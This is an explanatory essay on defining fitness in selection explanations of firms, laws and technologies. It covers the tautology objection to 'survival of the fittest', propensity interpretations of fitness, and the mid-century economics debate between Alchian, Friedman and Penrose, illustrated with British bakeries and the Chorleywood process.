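# Defining fitness for firms, institutions and technologies

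## What does fitness mean when the thing selected is not an organism?

A selection explanation attributes a change in a population to members with certain features lasting longer, growing more or being copied more often than members without them. Biologists explain the spread of dark moths in sooty districts this way. Economists, sociologists and historians have applied the same reasoning to firms, laws and machines, arguing, for example, that one kind of company displaced another because it was fitter. "Fitness" is whatever measure of success the explanation relies on, and researchers outside biology do not agree on what that measure should be.

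*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) recounts how Darwin himself applied natural selection to the elements of language and to tribes with different moral habits, and how Walter Bagehot and Thorstein Veblen soon extended it to nations, customs and businesses. The central modern work in economics is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared the routines of firms to genes. Researchers in this tradition claim that populations of firms and populations of animals share a few abstract features, and that the same form of explanation therefore fits both, but they need not believe that genes explain business.

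Suppose a town has ten bakeries, two of which have a quicker way of making dough. A selection explanation of the quick method's spread has three parts. The first is variation, meaning that the bakeries differ in how they work. The second is inheritance, which here means only that a method carries over from one week to the next and can pass to another bakery, for example when a neighbour copies it or hires away an employee. The third is differential success. Quick bakeries have lower costs, so they close less often or more of their neighbours copy them. If every baker picked a new method at random each morning, a method's success this year would not affect how common it was next year, so selection could not occur.

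These three parts form a framework that explains little until someone adds the facts of a particular case. Aldrich and colleagues point out that natural selection alone cannot explain why some birds are drab and others colourful; the explanation also requires facts about predators and mates. For the bakeries, it requires facts about flour, wages and what customers will pay.

Britain's bread trade is a real example. In 1961 researchers at Chorleywood, outside London, published a process that replaced three hours of fermentation with brief, intensive mechanical mixing. Maunder reports in *The Bread Industry in the United Kingdom*, a study from the end of the 1960s, that the process yielded about four per cent more bread from the same flour and tolerated cheaper English wheat. Within six years the large mechanised bakeries, known as plant bakeries, were using it for three quarters of their bread.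 Master bakers, the small independent craftsmen, adopted it more slowly because they had to buy special mixers.

### What others copy, and what competes

Philosophers of biology would call the bakery an interactor and its method a replicator. A replicator is something that gets copied, such as a gene, a habit or a way of making dough. An interactor, such as an organism, meets the environment as a whole and carries replicators with it. The philosopher David Hull defined an interactor as an entity whose interactions with its environment cause some replicators to multiply more than others.

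In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) argue that firms are interactors and that routines are their replicators. A routine, in their sense, is an organisation's standing disposition to act in a certain way when prompted, not the behaviour itself. A firm that shuts for the weekend keeps its routines, and the usual cues trigger them again on Monday morning. Routines spread when staff change jobs, when consultants carry a practice from one client to the next, when a company models a second plant on its first, or when a law requires everyone to adopt the same procedure.

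The case for treating the firm as the interactor and its routines as the replicators is that they share a fate. If a firm fails, its routines very probably disappear too, because they consist of people's interlocking habits and the people disperse. The employees' personal habits and skills do not disappear in the same way, so they are not the firm's replicators. Routines also interact with the outside world through the firm, which signs contracts, sells bread and runs out of money. Aldrich and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on this, and that other Darwinians treat ideas as the replicators and individuals or groups as the interactors.

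A routine and the firms that use it need separate measures of success. When a firm dies, its own copy of a routine dies with it, but the routine survives in every other firm that has adopted it. The Chorleywood process, a method of making bread, is an example. According to *The Worst Thing Since Sliced Bread*, a paper on its history, small bakers had turned to a research association for help against the bread factories. The resulting method flourished, but the small bakers lost their trade to the factories, which adopted the method themselves and benefited from the growth of supermarkets.

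The decline in the number of bakers was well under way before anyone had heard of the process, though, so the process should not be blamed for it. Maunder gives the number of bakers claiming the government's bread subsidy as 20,646 in 1942 and 12,522 in 1955. Most of these bakers did not go bankrupt. Between 1949 and 1955 the number of claimants fell by nearly 4,000, but there were only 148 bankruptcy orders against bakers in those seven years. Larger companies bought many of the rest.

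Takeovers make firm deaths hard to count. Hodgson and Knudsen compare an acquired firm to Jonah, who stayed alive inside the whale, rather than to a mouse eaten by a cat, so they would not count absorption as death. But they also cite research suggesting that teams and routines seldom survive mergers intact, which makes cases like Jonah's possible but fairly rare. Conversely, a firm can drop a routine and continue to do well.

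### Keeping some members, or producing new ones

Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, credits Price with "a profound insight into the nature of selection". Price's general definition of selection compares a population at two times. Each later member must correspond to an earlier one, either by being the same thing, by deriving from it, or by containing a copy of part of it. Selection has occurred if the amounts of the various members have changed in a way that is "non-randomly related" to some trait they have.

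The definition covers two different processes. In subset selection, the later population is what remains of the earlier one. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, give the example of a wolverine that raises the average speed of a reindeer herd by killing the slow ones, although no reindeer has become faster. Bankruptcy has the same effect on an industry. In successor selection, which they also call generative selection, the later population includes new members that resemble earlier ones, as calves resemble their parents or a copied routine resembles its source.

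Subset selection by elimination can only remove variety, so repeating it eventually leaves one member or none. Successor selection can continue indefinitely because copying is imperfect and each round introduces slight variations.

The two processes also call for different measures of success. Where members can only stay or go, survival is the natural measure. Where members leave successors, survival can mislead badly, and one has to count copies instead. A bakery that closes after five years, having passed its method to six others, has done more to spread its method than one that keeps its recipe secret for a century.

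The town of ten bakeries shows how much can hang on this choice. Suppose that over a year two of the eight slow bakeries close and two others switch to the quick method. Eight bakeries remain, four of them quick, so the quick share has risen from 20 to 50 per cent. What did selection contribute? Price devised an identity for such questions, the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to change within members:

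average fitness × change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) + E(fitness × change in the member's own trait)

The first term on the right, a covariance, is large when members with the trait do better than the rest. The second is the average change within members, weighted by their fitness. If the members are bakeries and fitness is survival, closures raise the quick method's share from 20 to 25 per cent. The other 25 points come from bakers switching methods, which the equation does not count as selection. Now let the members be copies of a method. The quick method had two copies and now has four, while the slow one had eight and now has four. No copy has changed, but some have multiplied and others have disappeared, so selection accounts for the whole 30-point rise. Because the events are the same in both cases, a writer who says that selection spread the method, without saying what was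 selected, leaves unclear how much of the spread selection explains.

### Absolute and relative, realised and expected

Absolute fitness is a member's own success, without comparison to others. In the example, the quick method ended the year with two copies for every one it began with, so its absolute fitness was 2, and the slow method's was 0.5. Relative fitness is absolute fitness divided by the population average. Ten copies became eight, so the average was 0.8 and the quick method's relative fitness was 2.5. Multiplying its old share, 20 per cent, by 2.5 gives its new share, 50 per cent. Because relative fitness determines how shares change, a method in a shrinking trade can lose copies every year and still gain share if its rivals lose them faster.

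All these figures describe realised fitness, the success that actually occurred. Expected fitness, which philosophers also call propensity fitness, is the success an entity is disposed to have in its environment, whatever actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry compares it to fragility, since an animal can be disposed to have many young and never have any, just as a glass can be fragile and never break. A well-run bakery that burns down in its first month had high expected fitness but low realised fitness. The distinction matters because the old charge that "the survival of the fittest" is an empty phrase is strongest when the fittest are defined as those that survived.

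Realised fitness can differ from expected fitness by chance, and drift is change in a population that comes from chance rather than from differences in fitness. By this standard, one of Hodgson and Knudsen's examples looks wrong. They allow that an avalanche that kills reindeer at random would also be subset selection, but Price's definition requires a non-random relation to a trait, which a random avalanche lacks. A few lines later they are stricter, and warn that a record of who survived (which biologists call "sorting") does not by itself show selection, because one must also find the cause.

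Fitness is hard to determine from counts alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two populations whose fitnesses are estimated at 7 to 3 but which then leave equal numbers of offspring. This may have been drift, or the estimate may have been wrong. Earlier counts can't settle which, because the 7 to 3 ratio may itself have been luck. Settling it requires evidence of fitness other than the counts, which for bakeries might be the cost of a loaf under each method.

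### Why offspring will not do

For most animals, it is fairly clear what to count when measuring fitness. A fox and its cubs are separate individuals of the same kind, and the cubs carry the fox's genes. Long life and strength contribute to a fox's evolutionary success insofar as they lead to more descendants, so biologists can compare these and other traits by their effect on the number of offspring.

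Even in biology, defining fitness by offspring has limits, because it is not obvious what counts as an offspring for a clonal organism, or for a termite colony together with the fungus it lives on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two proposals for such cases. Leigh Van Valen wanted to measure fitness by the expansion of a system's control over energy, and Frédéric Bouchard by a lineage's propensity to persist through time. Social scientists who measure fitness by growth or survival therefore have precedents in work on biological fitness.

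Firms sometimes have something like children. Hodgson and Knudsen (2013), in *Darwin's Conjecture Blog*, count spin-offs as offspring, but they think that much copying in society is diffusion, in which routines pass between existing firms without creating a new one. They therefore define a firm's fitness by its routines' propensity to replicate. A successful firm usually grows rather than reproduces. It may also merge, split, or go bankrupt and reopen the next day with the same staff under a new name.

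Fitness is even harder to define for a legal system, because a country usually amends the one it has, and another country that borrows from it may take only a single statute. For an engine design, one could count the engines that factories build to it, the manufacturers that adopt it, or the later designs that borrow from it, but these numbers need not rise and fall together. Hodgson and Knudsen exclude artefacts such as pottery and furniture from their account because they consider them neither replicators nor interactors, though they allow that technologies might replicate.

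In place of offspring, writers on social selection have mainly used five measures:

- Survival: whether a member still exists after a given period, or how long it lasts.
- Growth: how fast its sales, output or workforce increases.
- Profit: what it earns above its costs.
- Market share: its portion of the industry's sales, or the change in that portion.
- Imitation by others: how many others take up its routines, rules or design.

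Different measures of fitness can give conflicting results for the same business. Maunder describes master bakers of the 1950s who sold out to the big milling groups, partly because the terms were attractive and partly because their families feared estate duty. Such a bakery scores badly on survival as an independent firm, but its owner may have made more money from the sale than from years of baking.

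## Is "the fittest survive" true by definition?

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. In the ordinary sense, "fit" means suited to the surroundings, so the phrase makes a claim about the world that could be false, since well-suited animals might have died as often as the rest. Biologists later wanted fitness to be a number. They had no scale for how well an animal suits a forest, but they could count its young. As a result, a principle that people had often disputed became a tautology, a statement that is true because of what its words mean. *The changeful fate of a groundbreaking insight* (Krohs, 2006) dates this change to the middle of the twentieth century.

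The usual example is the British biologist C. H. Waddington, who wrote in 1968, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation" (gametes are eggs and sperm). On that definition, saying that the fittest leave the most gametes adds no information. Waddington had already recognized this in a 1960 passage that Philosophy Now reproduces, where he called natural selection a tautology, "a statement of an inevitable although previously unrecognized relation". He did not think this was a defect, but the philosopher Karl Popper did. In his book *Objective Knowledge*, Popper complained that "we have no other criterion of fitness than survival", so calling the survivors the fittest hardly differs from calling them the survivors.

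The circularity charge can be written out as an argument:

1. A statement that is true by definition cannot explain why anything happened.
2. Selection explanations rest on the statement that the fittest survive.
3. "The fittest" means those that survive.
4. By premise 3, "the fittest survive" means that those that survive survive, which is true by definition.
5. So selection explanations explain nothing.

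The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep selection explanations has to reject premise 1, 2 or 3. The argument is just as strong if we replace survival throughout with another kind of success, such as offspring, sales growth or persistence.

Popper himself backed away from the charge in a 1978 article, part of which *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010) reprints. He counted himself "among the culprits" and said that the great Darwinists had misled him, since Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and others had written much as Waddington did. He also noticed that Waddington had credited natural selection with enormous explanatory power in the same place where he called it a tautology, even though a tautology has no explanatory power.

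Popper had earlier dealt with this problem by calling natural selection a "metaphysical research programme". Dolbeault's *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program* explains this as a framework that guides scientific work but isn't itself testable. In 1978 Popper still thought natural selection guided research in this way, but he now thought it could be tested. He wrote that severe tests were hard to come by but some existed, and that people could watch selection happen in the dark moths of industrial districts. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to the later Popper the view that the theory is respectable but untestable, but he had given up that view by 1978.

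### A disposition need not show itself

The main reply to the charge that "the fittest survive" is true by definition came from Robert Brandon in 1978 and from Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, who proposed the propensity interpretation. On this view fitness is expected fitness, a disposition to leave various numbers of offspring, each with some probability. Waddington's definition, which counts gametes, measures realised fitness, meaning what an organism actually leaves.

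The reply denies premise 3. "The fittest" now means those disposed to survive, whether or not they did. The philosopher Michael Scriven had shown in 1959 why the difference matters, using the example of identical twins, one of whom is killed by lightning. If fitness is actual success, the surviving twin was fitter, though the twins did not differ in any way that affected their fates. The dispositional definition instead treats them as equally fit and one as unlucky. Fitter organisms sometimes leave fewer young, just as sturdy glasses sometimes break before fragile ones. "The fittest survive" is therefore not true by definition, because it is sometimes false.

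A critic may object that defining fitness as a disposition to leave offspring is still circular, like the explanation given by a doctor in Molière's play that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds by comparing fitness to magnetism. We identify a magnet by what it does to iron filings, but the notion of magnetism isn't empty, because it rests on the molecular structure of the metal, which a magnet has even if it never comes near a filing. Scientists also don't usually require a theoretical term to have a meaning independent of its causes and effects. The logical positivists, a school of philosophers, tried to supply such meanings and failed.

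This seems a good answer, but the disposition itself still needs explaining. Magnetism explains something because physicists can say what in the metal produces it. By the same standard, a biologist who says only that one moth is more disposed to leave young has explained very little, and has to add that the moth is dark and the tree trunk sooty. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, includes this requirement by defining fitness as a probabilistic ability "based on heritable physical traits" to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population, over a specified number of generations.

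### Putting a number on the disposition

An organism may have a disposition to leave anywhere from zero to twenty offspring, with a probability for each number. To compare organisms, biologists need to reduce those probabilities to a single figure. Brandon's first proposal was to take the average, weighting each possible number of offspring by its probability. On this measure, an organism with an even chance of leaving none or four has a fitness of 2.

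The average number of offspring is a poor guide to fitness. Suppose that organism *a* has two offspring every year, that organism *b* has one in odd years and three in even years, and that parents die once they have bred. Both average two a year, but after ten years *a* has 2^10 = 1,024 descendants, while *b* has 1^5 × 3^5 = 243. (The Stanford Encyclopedia, which takes the example from Brandon, gives 512 for *a*, but that is only nine doublings.) Reproduction multiplies, so a year with few offspring leaves fewer parents in every later year. The geometric mean, which for *b* is the square root of 1 × 3, or about 1.73, predicts its growth correctly.

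If a coin toss decides whether each year is lean or good, the expected number of *b*'s descendants after ten years is exactly 1,024, the same as for *a*, but a few very lucky runs account for most of that figure. *b* needs at least seven good years out of ten to overtake *a*, and the chance of that is about 17 per cent. If fitness means expected offspring, the two are equally fit, although *a* will have more descendants about five times in six.

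In 1990 Brandon added a correction:

A*(O, E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ − f(E, σ²)

Here A* is the fitness of organism O in environment E. The Qᵢ are the possible numbers of offspring that O might have, and P(Qᵢ) is the probability of each. The sum (Σ) of the products is the expected number of offspring, as before. The new term, f(E, σ²), is some function of the environment and the variance σ², which measures how widely the numbers scatter around their average. For *b*, this correction has to be about 0.27 to bring 2 down to 1.73.

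Brandon could not say in general what f is, since one has to study each case before writing down the function that suits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that where average fitness is low, selection sometimes favours higher variance, so the correction can change sign, and that lopsided distributions need a further term. It says the list of terms probably never ends, because every way of leaving more offspring provokes some counter-strategy among competitors. If biologists can settle the formula only after seeing which organisms do well, they are again inferring fitness from success, as the critic objected.

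Pence and Ramsey (2013), in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, bring two more cases that Brandon's formula misses. Some fruit flies carry a mutation that leaves the number of their offspring unchanged but makes every one of those offspring sterile. And an organism that has its two young at the age of five will, other things being equal, outbreed one that has two young at ten, though their offspring counts are the same. Pence and Ramsey blame the habit of looking one generation ahead. Their own formula follows the organism's line into the indefinite future:

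F = exp( lim(t→∞) (1/t) × ∫ Pr(ω) × ln φ(ω, t) dω )

In this formula, each ω (omega) is one possible future for the organism's line of descent, and φ(ω, t) is the number of descendants alive at time t in that future. The logarithm, ln, turns multiplication into addition, so that a very large family in one lucky future no longer dominates the average. The integral, ∫, adds up over all futures, weighting each by its probability, Pr(ω). Dividing by t gives growth per unit of time, the limit lets t increase without end, and exp undoes the logarithm. F is thus the factor by which the line tends to multiply in each unit of time over the long run.

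The formula gives 2 for *a* and 1.73 for *b*, whether *b*'s lean years alternate with good ones or come at random. A fly whose offspring are all sterile has no later descendants to count. Early breeders score higher because the formula uses time rather than generations. When variance is negligible and no effects are delayed beyond one generation, F reduces to Brandon's original average, which is why that simple measure so often works.

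Pence and Ramsey compare an organism that is certain to have one offspring with another that has an even chance of having none or two. Both have one offspring on average. But if every descendant runs the same risk independently, the second organism's line has an 86 per cent chance of dying out within ten generations, and that chance approaches certainty over time.

The illustration also exposes a weakness in how the formula handles extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if a line has any chance of dying out, as every real line does, the formula taken literally gives it a fitness of zero. Pence and Ramsey therefore assume that lines cannot die out. They grant that this is biologically unrealistic and suggest, as one repair, that extinction should mean falling below some small number. They also assume that the process generating the probabilities does not change over time,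 which rules out chaotic populations, and that crowding does not affect success. This last assumption is severe, because crowding limits every biological population, as Smith, Doulcier and colleagues point out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. Pence and Ramsey refer readers to more elaborate mathematics for such cases and concede that their formula is not fully general.

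Smith and colleagues question, more fundamentally, whether any single number can measure fitness. In one of their examples, organisms give birth at a rate of 0.2 and die at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, so they leave two offspring each on average and the population grows at a rate of 0.1. Doubling both rates doubles the growth rate to 0.2 but leaves the average at two offspring. A biologist can use the lifetime average, together with its variance, to work out how likely a rare new type is to escape early extinction, and the growth rate to work out how common the type will be by a given date. F measures long-run growth, so it bears on how common a type becomes but not on its chance of escaping early extinction.

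These counterexamples damage the reply to the circularity charge less than the amount of argument over them suggests. Pence and Ramsey separate the claim that fitness is a disposition from any formula that reduces the disposition to one number, and every counterexample above is aimed at a formula. Premise 3 is false if being disposed to succeed differs from succeeding, and it does differ, even if no one ever finds a perfect summary of the disposition. The counterexamples do show that "fitter" has no settled meaning until someone specifies the period and the outcome.

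### Problem-solving, bookkeeping and necessary truth

Another way to deny premise 3 is to return to the peg and the hole. In 1995, Daniel Dennett proposed that one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the "design problems" set by the environment more fully. Philosophers call this ecological fitness. Its appeal is that one could judge a bird's fitness by looking at its wings and the local winds, without waiting to count chicks. But the Stanford Encyclopedia finds two faults with it. First, there may be as many design problems as there are features of the environment that affect survival, and nobody knows how to count those features or add up a bird's scores on them. Second, the natural answer to what makes something a problem for the bird is that it hinders the bird from leaving descendants, which brings success back into the definition.

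Mohan Matthen and André Ariew drew a more radical conclusion in 2002. They distinguished the everyday notion of fitness, being well suited, from the number that population biologists use in predictions, which they called "a measure of evolutionary change not a cause". On their view, this number is like the rate of inflation, which summarises thousands of price rises but doesn't cause any of them. One argument for this is that variance affects which type spreads, yet it belongs only to a population. No single organism has the variance of its type, just as no single molecule of a gas has the gas's entropy.

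If Matthen and Ariew are right, premise 2 misdescribes how biologists explain things. On their view, individual births and deaths, each with its own causes, change the population, and fitness is only a summary of them. Their opponents object that a summary alone cannot distinguish selection from drift, since either can make a type more common by the same amount. Pence and Ramsey add that many people adopted the summary view because every formula for the propensity had failed, and that a formula without those failures removes this reason. It removes the reason only for populations in which crowding has no effect.

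Elliott Sober argues against premise 1. He allows that "if x is fitter than y, then x will probably have more descendants than y" may be a necessary truth, but holds that it can still be part of a causal explanation. For example, a bakery with ten sacks of flour that uses two a day runs out after five days. It is a necessary truth that ten divided by two is five, but this still helps explain why the flour ran out when it did, because the bakery's supply and rate of use could have been different.

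Necessary truths can also be far from obvious. Smith and colleagues describe a 1927 calculation by Haldane, who considered a mutation whose carriers leave 1 + s offspring on average while everyone else leaves one. He found that such a mutation has about a 2s chance of escaping extinction. With an advantage of one per cent, about 98 out of 100 such mutations disappear despite being beneficial. This result follows mathematically from the assumptions, but nobody could have deduced it from the meaning of "fitness".

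Sober's point is sound, but it defends only the general principle, not any particular explanation. For that, someone still has to supply the ten sacks, or Haldane's s. If the only way to find s is to count the carriers' descendants, the explanation is as empty as Popper thought.

### Luck, or a bad estimate?

That danger is real whenever past success is the only evidence of fitness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, where an even generation followed the 7 to 3 estimate, the earlier counts may also have been due to luck. Checking them requires counts from still earlier generations, which are open to the same doubt, and so on without end.

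When numbers are small, either drift or a bad estimate of fitness could plausibly explain an unexpected result. Suppose that each generation has ten places. If the first type has a 70 per cent chance of filling each place, the two types will still split the places evenly about one time in ten. If the types are equally fit, the first type will still fill seven or more places about one time in six. Suárez (2022), in *The Complex Nexus of Evolutionary Fitness*, complains that the debate has at times confused propensities, probabilities and frequencies. That confusion is harmful here because "seven in ten" is the frequency that occurred, while the propensity is whatever made it likely, and quite different propensities can produce the same frequency.

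Larger counts help rule out chance more than the Stanford Encyclopedia acknowledges. If two equal types competed for 1,000 places, each filled independently, a split of 700 to 300 would almost never occur. But collecting counts that large often requires pooling many years of data, which assumes that conditions stayed the same throughout. Even then, a lopsided count shows only that something other than chance favoured one type, not what it was.

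The Encyclopedia avoids circularity by appealing to ecological fitness, though it admits of no precise definition. If a biologist can see that one type solves an identifiable problem better, such as finding water in a drought, that is evidence of fitness that doesn't depend on counting how many of each type there are. This doesn't require a complete list of design problems. It is enough to find one independent trait, meaning a feature that can be measured without looking at who succeeded.

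### A test for selection claims

These arguments yield the same test for moths and bakeries. A selection claim has content if the person making it can name an independent trait, explain how that trait raises expected success, and say what would show the claim to be false.

The claim that the Chorleywood process spread through British bread factories because it was fitter is circular if the only evidence of its fitness is that it spread. The claim is better if it adds that the process made more bread from the same flour, which anyone can check by weighing loaves, without knowing which bakeries stayed in business. A bakery that uses less flour per loaf can cut its prices or keep the savings, and either should help it survive or grow. The claim could also have been wrong, because factories that adopted the process might have fared no better than similar factories that did not.

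The demand for an independent trait rules out some descriptions that sound like traits. If people call a company "well managed" because it made money, their description already includes its success. The same is true of "robust" and "adaptable" when the evidence for them is that the thing has survived.

A measurable trait is not enough by itself, because survivors always have something in common. The bakeries left in a town after a bad decade might all have green doors. Pence and Ramsey point out that every mammal has its own pattern of hair follicles, and that although hair matters to survival, it does not follow that each small difference in pattern makes one animal fitter than another. Anyone who credits survival to a trait therefore also has to explain how the trait helps survival, in enough detail that someone could check each step.

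The possibility of being wrong needs the most care, because the propensity interpretation allows the fitter to fail by bad luck. Someone who blames luck for every failure may still name a trait and a mechanism, but is no longer making a claim that could be wrong. To avoid this, they can say in advance how far the results would have to differ from the prediction to count against it. If they predict a 7 to 3 split, an even split among ten offspring could plausibly be bad luck, but an even split among a thousand would be too unlikely to blame on luck.

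The test does not require a general definition of fitness, which philosophers have sought for half a century without agreeing on one. But the claimant must say which kind of success the trait is supposed to raise, because a trait that raises profit may do nothing for survival, as with the bakers who sold out to the milling groups.

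## Does the charge of circularity defeat selection explanations of firms?

Economists took up natural selection during a dispute over how businesses set their prices. Textbooks taught that a firm maximises profit by comparing the cost of making one more unit with the revenue that unit brings in, a method called marginal analysis. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead price by a rule of thumb, based on their full costs. Richard Lester also attacked the textbook view in 1946, and Fritz Machlup defended it. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, quotes Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who later called both positions irrelevant. If only the firms whose decisions turn out well survive in the market, it hardly matters how businessmen think they set prices.

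The circularity charge applies to this argument. If good decisions are defined as whatever the surviving firms decided, then the claim that the market keeps firms that make good decisions means only that surviving firms survive. To escape the charge, an economist has to pass the three-part test by naming a trait, describing the mechanism through which it affects survival, and stating what evidence would refute the explanation.

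### Profit without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms cannot know in advance what a decision will bring, because each option has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Suppose one plan offers a higher average profit than another but also a greater risk of heavy loss. A firm may prefer one of them, but it cannot choose between them simply by aiming to maximise profit. Alchian argued that the market selects only on the profits firms actually make: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." Positive profits go to firms that do better than their actual rivals, even if no firm makes the largest profit possible, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf.

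His illustration was travellers who leave Chicago, each picking a road at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might call them far-sighted. If someone moves the petrol to another road, a different group gets going again, though nobody has changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict which travellers will keep moving without knowing why they chose their roads.

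The example is not circular, because anyone can find petrol stations on a map without watching which cars keep going. Alchian's more realistic example works the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says in a survey that he will not change his workforce. Firms that employ few workers for the capital they own now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls. This claim passes the whole test, because one can measure a firm's ratio before knowing whether it survives, the wage bill explains how the ratio affects survival, and the claim would be false if firms with high ratios failed no more often than the others.

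The general claim about profits and survivors is weaker. It is not a tautology, since a firm's accounts show its profit before anyone knows whether it will close. It also has exceptions. A rich owner can carry a loss-making firm for years, and a profitable firm can disappear in a takeover. But a firm that has no outside money and keeps making losses must eventually run out of cash, as a matter of arithmetic. Profit is also a kind of success, so the claim connects one kind of success to another and leaves open which features of a firm produce either.

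Alchian warned against inferring skill from long survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian says that a hundred-odd pairs will still be playing after ten years and a dozen after a thousand, though the arithmetic gives closer to eighty and eight. We therefore can't conclude anything about a firm's management from its lasting a hundred years until we know how many firms started out with it.

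### From profitable firms to the best possible firms

Alchian claimed only that relatively better firms survive, but other economists soon claimed more, as Tokumaru recounts in *Innovation and Organization*. In 1951 Stephen Enke, Alchian's colleague, argued that where competition is active, only firms whose decisions are close to the best possible survive in the long run. He concluded that economists could make predictions about a whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit.

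In 1953 Milton Friedman turned this into a defence of economic theory in general. Firms may decide by habit or by chance, he wrote in a passage that *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017) reprints. But whenever the result matches what a well-informed profit maximiser would have done, "the business will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand". Other firms lose resources and survive only on money from outside. On this argument, economists may assume that firms maximise profit, however badly that describes how firms decide.

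Friedman's sentence gives a mechanism, the reinvestment of profit. But the trait, "behaves as a profit maximiser would", is independent of survival only if someone works out from a firm's costs and customers what maximising would require, then compares this with what the firm did. An economist who does this makes a claim that could be false. However, much of the argument's appeal was that it spared economists this work, because they could presume that a firm that had lasted was maximising. Used this way, "maximising" just means having survived, and the circularity charge succeeds. Friedman also argued from the theory's record of successful prediction, and the charge does not affect that argument.

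Even without the circularity, Friedman's conclusion does not follow from Alchian's premises. Suppose a loaf sells for £1.00 and three bakeries can make it for 90p, 95p and £1.10. The third bakery fails and the other two survive, so a bakery can survive without having the lowest costs. If the 90p bakery expands until the price falls to 92p, the 95p bakery fails too. This is the active competition Enke had in mind. But a method that would make a loaf for 80p has no effect on which bakeries survive if nobody has tried it. Alchian saw this, and wrote that what counts is "the various actions actually tried", not some set of perfect ones.

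### Penrose against the biologists' language

The economist Edith Penrose attacked the approach in 1952. Her central passage, which the blog post *Economics and Biology* (2020) reprints, concerns where competition comes from. Darwin derived the struggle for existence from the observations that organisms tend to multiply geometrically and that their numbers nevertheless stay roughly constant. Firms do not breed, so something else has to explain why more of them appear than the market can support. Economists explain this by the wish to make money. Alchian's travellers have no such wish, and Penrose argued that if businessmen were like them, nothing would account for competition.

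Penrose was right about part of what Alchian needed. A traveller runs out of petrol even on an empty road, and a bakery that spends more than it takes in will close however few rivals it has. But its income depends heavily on its rivals. The only bakery in a valley can charge enough to cover very wasteful methods, so without new entrants selection still operates but removes few firms. This is a bigger problem for Enke and Friedman, who needed competition strong enough to remove all but the best. Penrose thought that observation of the real world gave little reason to assume that "only the best adapted firms can survive". Observation cannot show that a tautology is false, so on this point she was treating the survival of the fittest as a doubtful claim about the world, not a circular one.

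Her objection about prediction comes closer to the circularity charge. Firms try to change their surroundings, and uncertainty makes them try harder. After a rise in wages, labour-heavy firms might move abroad, lobby for a tariff or persuade customers to pay extra for handmade goods. To predict which firms will survive, an economist would have to foresee these reactions and then the reactions to them, and Tokumaru quotes Penrose's view that economists know very little about either. If economists cannot state the conditions of survival beforehand, they can only infer them from the firms that survived, which would be circular. How much this matters depends on the period, since the direct effect of the wage bill may well outweigh these reactions over a year or two but probably not over thirty years.

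*Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon 2023) discusses a further exchange, between Penrose and Alchian. Penrose argued that anyone who could predict which firms will survive would in effect know how to make a profit, so businessmen could use the same knowledge. Alchian replied in 1953 that knowing the conditions of survival differs from knowing how to meet them. His reply fits many cases. An economist in 1955 could have said that bakeries able to get more bread from a sack of flour would do well, but no baker could have learned the Chorleywood process from that remark. The reply does not fit the travellers, who only need to hear where the petrol is. Alchian's distinction therefore protects selection explanations better when the successful trait is hard to acquire than when rivals can adopt it once they know about it.

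Penrose also objected to the use of analogy. Levallois reports in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose distinguished analogies that only add colour from those meant to explain, and thought Alchian's was meant to explain. She also worried about its political implications, writing that to leave the growth of firms to laws of nature surrounds it with an air of "naturalness" and inevitability. A footnote gave John D. Rockefeller's comparison of a large business to the American Beauty rose, which a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the early buds around it.

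Alchian answered that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy", which he had added because readers of a draft thought it would help. Levallois suspects that this may have been an easy way out, but also finds that the argument takes its logic from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts how a gas behaves without following any one molecule. The wage example supports Alchian, since it works just as well without the references to plants and heredity. So the complaints about analogy do not defeat the argument, and only the objection about prediction has much to do with circularity. Where competition comes from is a separate question, which economists had to answer with facts about who enters a trade and why.

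### What has to persist

None of these economists had written down a model of the process. *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter 1964) provided one. Friedman had conflated the action a firm takes with the rule by which it decides, and the model separates them. In Tokumaru's description of the model, every firm has its own rule for setting output and prices. Profitable firms reinvest and grow, loss-making firms shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The process stops when all the remaining firms break even.

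For the survivors to behave as profit maximisers, several things have to be true at once:

- Firms keep their rules long enough for profits and losses to accumulate.
- At least one firm already follows the profit-maximising rule.
- Firms that make profits use them to grow.
- Market conditions stay much the same while the sorting goes on.

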